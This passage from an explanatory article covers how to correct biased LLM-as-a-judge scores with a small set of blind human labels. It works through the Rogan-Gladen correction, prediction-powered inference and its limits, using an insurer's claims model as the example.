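Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act also addresses these loops, in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into service. Developers must build these systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. The duty doesn't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

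Article 15(4) probably wouldn't bind this insurer even then. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not deciding storm damage claims. It is also unclear whether a system "continues to learn" if its developer trains each new version separately and then replaces the old one.

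## How far a few blind labels can correct many model grades

Blind labels are accurate but expensive, so an evaluator can have a cheaper judge model grade everything and have people label only a small random sample blind. The judge's grades are biased, but comparing them with the blind labels on the sample shows how far they are off, and the evaluator can correct the overall score by that amount.

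Suppose the insurer's model grades its own decisions on 1,000 letters and passes 92% of them, as before. The insurer also draws another 200 letters at random, gets a blind label for the model's decision on each, and has the model grade those decisions too. Assume for now that the blind labels are always right.

The 200 labels alone would give an accuracy estimate of about 80%, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 points. The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance, and a 95% margin is about twice as wide. The 1,000 model grades are useful only if they reduce the standard error.

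### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the older method in 1978, for medical screening tests. Some outputs pass because they are right, and others pass although they are wrong:

pass rate = true accuracy × share of right outputs passed + (1 − true accuracy) × false pass rate

Solving for the true accuracy gives the correction used earlier for reviewers, now in terms of a judge's pass rates:

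true accuracy = (pass rate − false pass rate) / (share of right outputs passed − false pass rate)

The self-grader passes 97.5% of right decisions and 70% of wrong ones, so the formula gives (0.92 − 0.70) / (0.975 − 0.70) = 0.22 / 0.275 = 0.80.

The formula can also correct for errors that the judge shares with the model, because these raise the false pass rate, which the blind sample measures. The earlier correction used the same accuracy for right and wrong decisions, which turned the correlated outside judge's score of 84% into 91%. That judge passes 97.75% of right decisions and 31% of wrong ones. With these two rates, the formula gives (0.844 − 0.31) / (0.9775 − 0.31) = 0.80.

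The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes wrong outputs as often as right ones. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the method fails at 0 because the results then contain no information about the true rate.

A small J makes the answer more sensitive to errors in every input. For the self-grader, 1 / 0.275 is 3.6, so a pass rate one point too high raises the answer by 3.6 points. A one-point error in the share of right decisions passed moves the answer by 2.9 points, and the same error in the false pass rate moves it by 0.7. But the false pass rate is the hardest to measure, because only about 40 of the 200 sampled decisions are wrong.

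Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to judge models and combine all three sources of uncertainty. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the calculation for the self-grader is:

- Pass rate, from 1,000 letters: 0.92 × 0.08 / 1,000 = 0.000074
- False pass rate, from 40 wrong decisions: 0.2² × 0.70 × 0.30 / 40 = 0.000210
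- Share of right decisions passed, from 160 right decisions: 0.8² × 0.975 × 0.025 / 160 = 0.000098
- Standard error: √(0.000074 + 0.000210 + 0.000098) / 0.275 = 0.071

The corrected score therefore has a standard error of 7.1 points, compared with 2.8 for the labels alone, so the insurer would do better to ignore the grades.

The insurer could easily miss this if it used the wrong formula for the interval. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* compares four standard intervals for the method. Three treat the test's error rates as exactly known, and the fourth, from Rogan and Gladen themselves, performs poorly. If the insurer treated the self-grader's error rates as known, it would report a standard error of 3.1 points instead of 7.1.

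### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a second method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), in 2023. It takes the judge's average grade and adds the average correction found in the sample:

estimated accuracy = judge's pass rate in the pool + average of (blind label − judge's grade) in the sample

Labels and grades are 1 for "right" and 0 for "wrong". The self-grader wrongly passes 14% of all letters, and for each of these the label minus the grade is −1. It wrongly fails 2%, and for each of these the difference is +1. The average difference across all letters is −0.12. Adding this to the self-grader's average grade of 0.92 gives an estimate of 0.80.

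The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, but its precision depends on how much the corrections vary:

- Variance of (label − grade): 0.14 + 0.02 − 0.12² = 0.1456
- Standard error: √(0.92 × 0.08 / 1,000 + 0.1456 / 200) = 0.028

This is 2.8 points, the same as for the blind labels alone. The labels have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so subtracting the self-grader's grades barely reduces the variance.

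A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight, *λ*:

estimated accuracy = average blind label + *λ* × (pass rate in the pool − pass rate in the sample)

A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI. The best weight depends on how closely grades and labels move together. With *n* labels and *N* graded outputs in the pool, it is

*λ* = covariance of label and grade / ((1 + *n* / *N*) × variance of grade)

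For the self-grader, this is 0.044 / (1.2 × 0.0736), or about 0.5, which lowers the standard error to 2.6 points. A larger pool would help only a little, because even with unlimited grades, the share of labels saved cannot exceed the squared correlation between labels and grades. That squared correlation is 0.044² / (0.16 × 0.0736) = 0.16, so the insurer could save at most about a sixth of its labels.

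Now suppose an outside judge passes only 20 of the 200 wrong decisions and fails only 20 of the 800 right ones. The variance of (label − grade) falls to 0.04, and the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000 + 0.04 / 200) = 0.019, or 1.9 points. The insurer would need 0.16 / 0.00036, or about 440 labels, to reach that precision without a judge.

This judge's raw pass rate is already 80% because its errors cancel out, but the insurer can't know that without the labels.

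The next table compares the methods, using 200 labels and a pool of 1,000. The last column gives the number of blind labels that would give the same precision without a judge.

| Judge | Youden's J | Rogan-Gladen standard error | PPI standard error | PPI++ standard error | Labels that PPI++ is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-grader | 0.28 | 7.1 points | 2.8 points | 2.6 points | 230 |
| Outside judge with correlated errors | 0.67 | 3.1 points | 2.3 points | 2.1 points | 360 |
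| Outside judge with 40 errors | 0.88 | 2.1 points | 1.9 points | 1.7 points | 550 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that, with random sampling and enough data, PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. For yes/no grades, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any method can be. In their simulations, when the judge was right only 60% of the time, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

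### How many labels to collect

The standard error formula for ordinary PPI can be turned around to give the number of labels needed:

labels needed = variance of (label − grade) / (target standard error² − variance of grade / size of pool)

Suppose the insurer wants a 95% margin of 4 points, which requires a standard error of about 2.04. The hours below are for the blind protocol with two annotators and an adjudicator.

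| Method, with a pool of 1,000 | Blind labels needed | Labelling time |
|---|---|---|
| Blind labels only | 384 | 70 hours |
| PPI with the self-grader | 425 | 77 hours |
| PPI with the correlated outside judge | 274 | 50 hours |
| PPI with the outside judge that makes 40 errors | 156 | 28 hours |

With the self-grader, ordinary PPI costs more than using no judge. PPI++ would need about 340 labels.

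The size of the pool matters more as the target margin gets smaller. For a margin of 3 points, the insurer would need about 680 blind labels if it used no model grades. With the best of these judges, it would need about 540 with a pool of 1,000 and about 180 with a pool of 10,000.

Comparing two models takes more labels. If one model is right 80% of the time and another 85%, the insurer would need about 900 blind labels for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming it tests them on separate letters. If it also had unlimited grades from a judge that errs on 4% of each model's letters, it would need about 250 blind labels for each.

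These calculations require the judge's error rates, which the insurer doesn't know at the start. It could label 50 letters first and use the results to plan the rest. For the Rogan-Gladen estimator, Lee and colleagues use such a pilot to decide how many right and how many wrong outputs to include, since estimating the two error rates rarely requires equal numbers of each. The insurer can do this only if it can find enough outputs of each kind, for example among letters it has already labelled blind.

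### Why a judge rarely replaces more than half of the labels

A judge has the least to offer when the model under test is better than the judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, subtitled "LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data", prove a limit for this case. They assume that

- every output is either right or wrong, and the judge gives a yes/no grade
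- the labels come from a random sample
- the method of estimation is right on average and uses only labels and grades, not the content of the outputs
- the judge's grades match the true labels at least half of the time, but no more often than the model is right.

Under these conditions, no method can make the labels worth more than twice their number, however many outputs the judge grades.

The proof has two parts. First, Dorner and colleagues show that no method meeting the first three conditions beats optimally weighted PPI, which multiplies the value of the labels by at most

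1 / (1 − squared correlation between labels and grades)

They then show that the squared correlation cannot exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model.

A count explains the second part. Suppose the model and the judge are each right on 800 of 1,000 letters, so each makes 200 mistakes. If the judge catches 150 of the model's errors, it wrongly passes the other 50. Its remaining 150 mistakes must be failing letters that the model got right. It therefore fails 300 letters, and only half of them contain errors. The proportion is still half if the judge catches more or fewer of the model's errors. If the judge makes more than 200 mistakes, fewer than half of the letters it fails contain errors.

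For a judge that fails wrong outputs more often than right ones, the squared correlation is the product of two fractions:

- (share of fails that are real errors − model's error rate) / (1 − model's error rate)
- (share of errors that the judge fails − judge's fail rate) / (1 − judge's fail rate)

The second fraction cannot exceed 1. If the model is wrong 20% of the time, the first cannot exceed (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.375, because at most half of the fails are real errors. So 200 labels are worth at most 200 / (1 − 0.375) = 320. As the model's error rate approaches zero, the maximum of the first fraction approaches one half and the limit approaches 400 labels.

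High agreement with the true labels doesn't remove this limit. If the model is right on 98% of letters, a judge that passes everything agrees with the true labels 98% of the time but provides no information. The gain from a judge can also be far less than a factor of two. Dorner and colleagues consider a model that gets right every question the judge would get right, plus some others. If the judge grades this model using its own answers as the key, it adds at most 12.5% to the value of the labels. On yes/no questions, its raw grades would also rank several such models in exactly the reverse order, because each extra right answer counts as a mistake.

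The limit no longer applies when checking is easier than answering and the judge therefore makes fewer mistakes than the model. Dorner and colleagues give a more general limit: if the judge makes *ε* times as many mistakes as the model, the factor is at most 2 / *ε*. The self-grader makes 160 mistakes and the model makes 200, so *ε* is 0.8 and the limit is 2.5, but the actual factor is 1.2. The outside judge makes 40 mistakes, so its limit is 10, and its actual factor is 4.3 if the pool is unlimited.

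That advantage can disappear as models improve. If the insurer's next model errs on 2% of letters and the outside judge still errs on 4%, the judge is less accurate than the model and the limit of two applies again.

There are two other partial ways around the limit. The judge could give a probability instead of a verdict, which provides more information. When Dorner and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 405B, every result improved, and in one case the factor slightly exceeded two, for a model about 5% less accurate than the judge. The insurer could also sample separately from different types of letter, since a judge that is weaker overall may be stronger on some of them. But when GPT-4 judged the stronger Claude model on 57 subjects, the factor stayed below two on every one.

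### Tests on real data

Dorner and colleagues tested judges from 2024 on multiple-choice questions and the MT-Bench comparisons. The factor stayed below two except in a few cases where the leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. It was often well below two even when the judge was better than the model it was judging. They also reviewed earlier applications of PPI to model evaluation and found that the judges rarely increased the value of the labels by more than 50%.

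The gain from adding model grades is still small with newer judges when the labels are people's preferences. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of about 55,000 human choices between two models' answers. If each side wins half of the comparisons and GPT-5.2 errs equally in both directions, the squared correlation between its choices and the human ones is about 0.13. Even with unlimited model grades, 200 human labels would then give about the same precision as 230 human labels alone.

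Lee and colleagues used similar data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. They estimated six models' win rates with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a random 10% of the human votes as the sample. They repeated this 100 times. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the trials. The raw scores were biased for all six models.

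The correction worked, but the researchers could have done better using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues calculate when Rogan-Gladen, with unlimited model grades, is more precise than using the same number of human labels directly. If a judge is equally accurate on right and wrong outputs, it has to be right more than about 85% of the time for Rogan-Gladen ever to be more precise, and more than about 89% of the time if the model's true accuracy is 80%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

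Chen, Lu and colleagues ran a smaller test comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using 414 to 494 human votes for each pair and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The 90% intervals based on raw grades contained the true win rate in almost all of 1,000 random splits in one case, and in none of them in several others. The PPI++ intervals contained it close to 90% of the time in every case.

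| Method | Average width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| PPI++ | 27 to 30 points |
| PPI | 35 to 44 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 76 to 96 points |

For comparison, the standard formula gives a width of about 24 to 26 points when applied to only the 41 to 49 human labels in each sample. The judges therefore seem to have added nothing in this test. Both were poor at the task, with J between 0.14 and 0.46.

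### When the sample is not what the method assumes

Both methods treat the sample's labels as the truth, so any error in the labels passes into the result. Suppose the insurer uses 200 corrections instead of blind labels, and its reviewers miss 40% of the errors and wrongly change 2% of the right decisions. The accuracy calculated from these labels is then 86.4%, and PPI and Rogan-Gladen also give 86.4% on average, whichever judge the insurer uses. More corrections would narrow the interval but would not remove the error.

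Corrections also make it harder to choose a judge. The best outside judge is right on 96% of letters and the self-grader on 84%, but if the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the judges', they match the corrections on about 88% and 86%, respectively. The outside judge is marked wrong each time it correctly rejects a decision that a reviewer mistakenly accepted.

Blind labels contain errors as well. With labels from the two-annotator protocol, both methods would give about 78%.

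A sample that isn't random causes a different problem. Suppose the insurer labels the 200 letters that its model marked as uncertain, and 90 of them are wrong. If the self-grader passes right and wrong decisions at its usual rates, it passes 85% of these letters, although only 55% are right. PPI subtracts this 30-point gap from the self-grader's pass rate for the whole pool and gives 62%.

Rogan-Gladen still gives 80%, because it needs only the two pass rates. Lee and colleagues consider this its main advantage. In their simulation, the sample's accuracy ranged from 25% to 75% while the pool's stayed at 50%. Of the five methods, only Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased.

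The advantage depends on the judge having the same rates in the sample and the pool. If the self-grader passes only half of the errors the model had marked as uncertain, Rogan-Gladen using that rate gives (0.92 − 0.50) / (0.975 − 0.50), or 88%. When the insurer knows each letter's chance of selection, it can weight the letters accordingly. If it uses earlier results to choose which letters to label next, the method needs further changes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on PPI for AI evaluation assumes a fixed sampling plan, though some newer versions allow adaptive ones.

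If the insurer reuses its labels for the next model, the corrected score can be wrong. In the earlier example, the current model gave a raw score of 88% to a new model that is right 85% of the time. It marked a much smaller share of the new model's errors as correct than of its own. If the insurer corrects that score with labels from the current model's decisions, PPI gives 76%. Rogan-Gladen gives (0.88 − 0.70) / 0.275, or about 65%, so the new model appears 15 points worse than the current one when it is really 5 points better. With labels from the new model's own decisions, both methods would give 85% on average.

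In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found the same kind of reversal on real questions. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, where Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grades | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
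| Rogan-Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels for each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | 14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Sharing labels between the models made the comparison much less accurate than using the raw grades. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated its lead, and the interval excluded the true difference. Results were similar with a second judge, Gemma 4 31B. On mathematics questions, where the models were almost equal, PPI++ came within about a point of the true difference, while shared Rogan-Gladen wrongly put Qwen ahead by 6 to 9 points.

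Fiedler therefore recommends measuring J separately for each model before comparing them. If the values clearly differ, the models shouldn't share labels. Similar values don't prove that sharing is safe. On mathematics, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction still failed. When J is low, he advises evaluators to weaken their claims rather than look for a method that gives a better result.

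According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most systems treat the judge's output as the truth or rely on informal fixes, such as trying several prompts. Under Fiedler's checklist, evaluators should name the correction they used, report the judge's error rates and say where the labels came from. With the best outside judge, the insurer could report: "Estimated accuracy is 80% (95% interval 76% to 84%), using PPI with a judge model's grades on 1,000 letters and blind labels for another 200 chosen at random. The current model decided all 1,200 letters. On the labelled letters, the judge passed 97.5% of right decisions and 10% of wrong ones."
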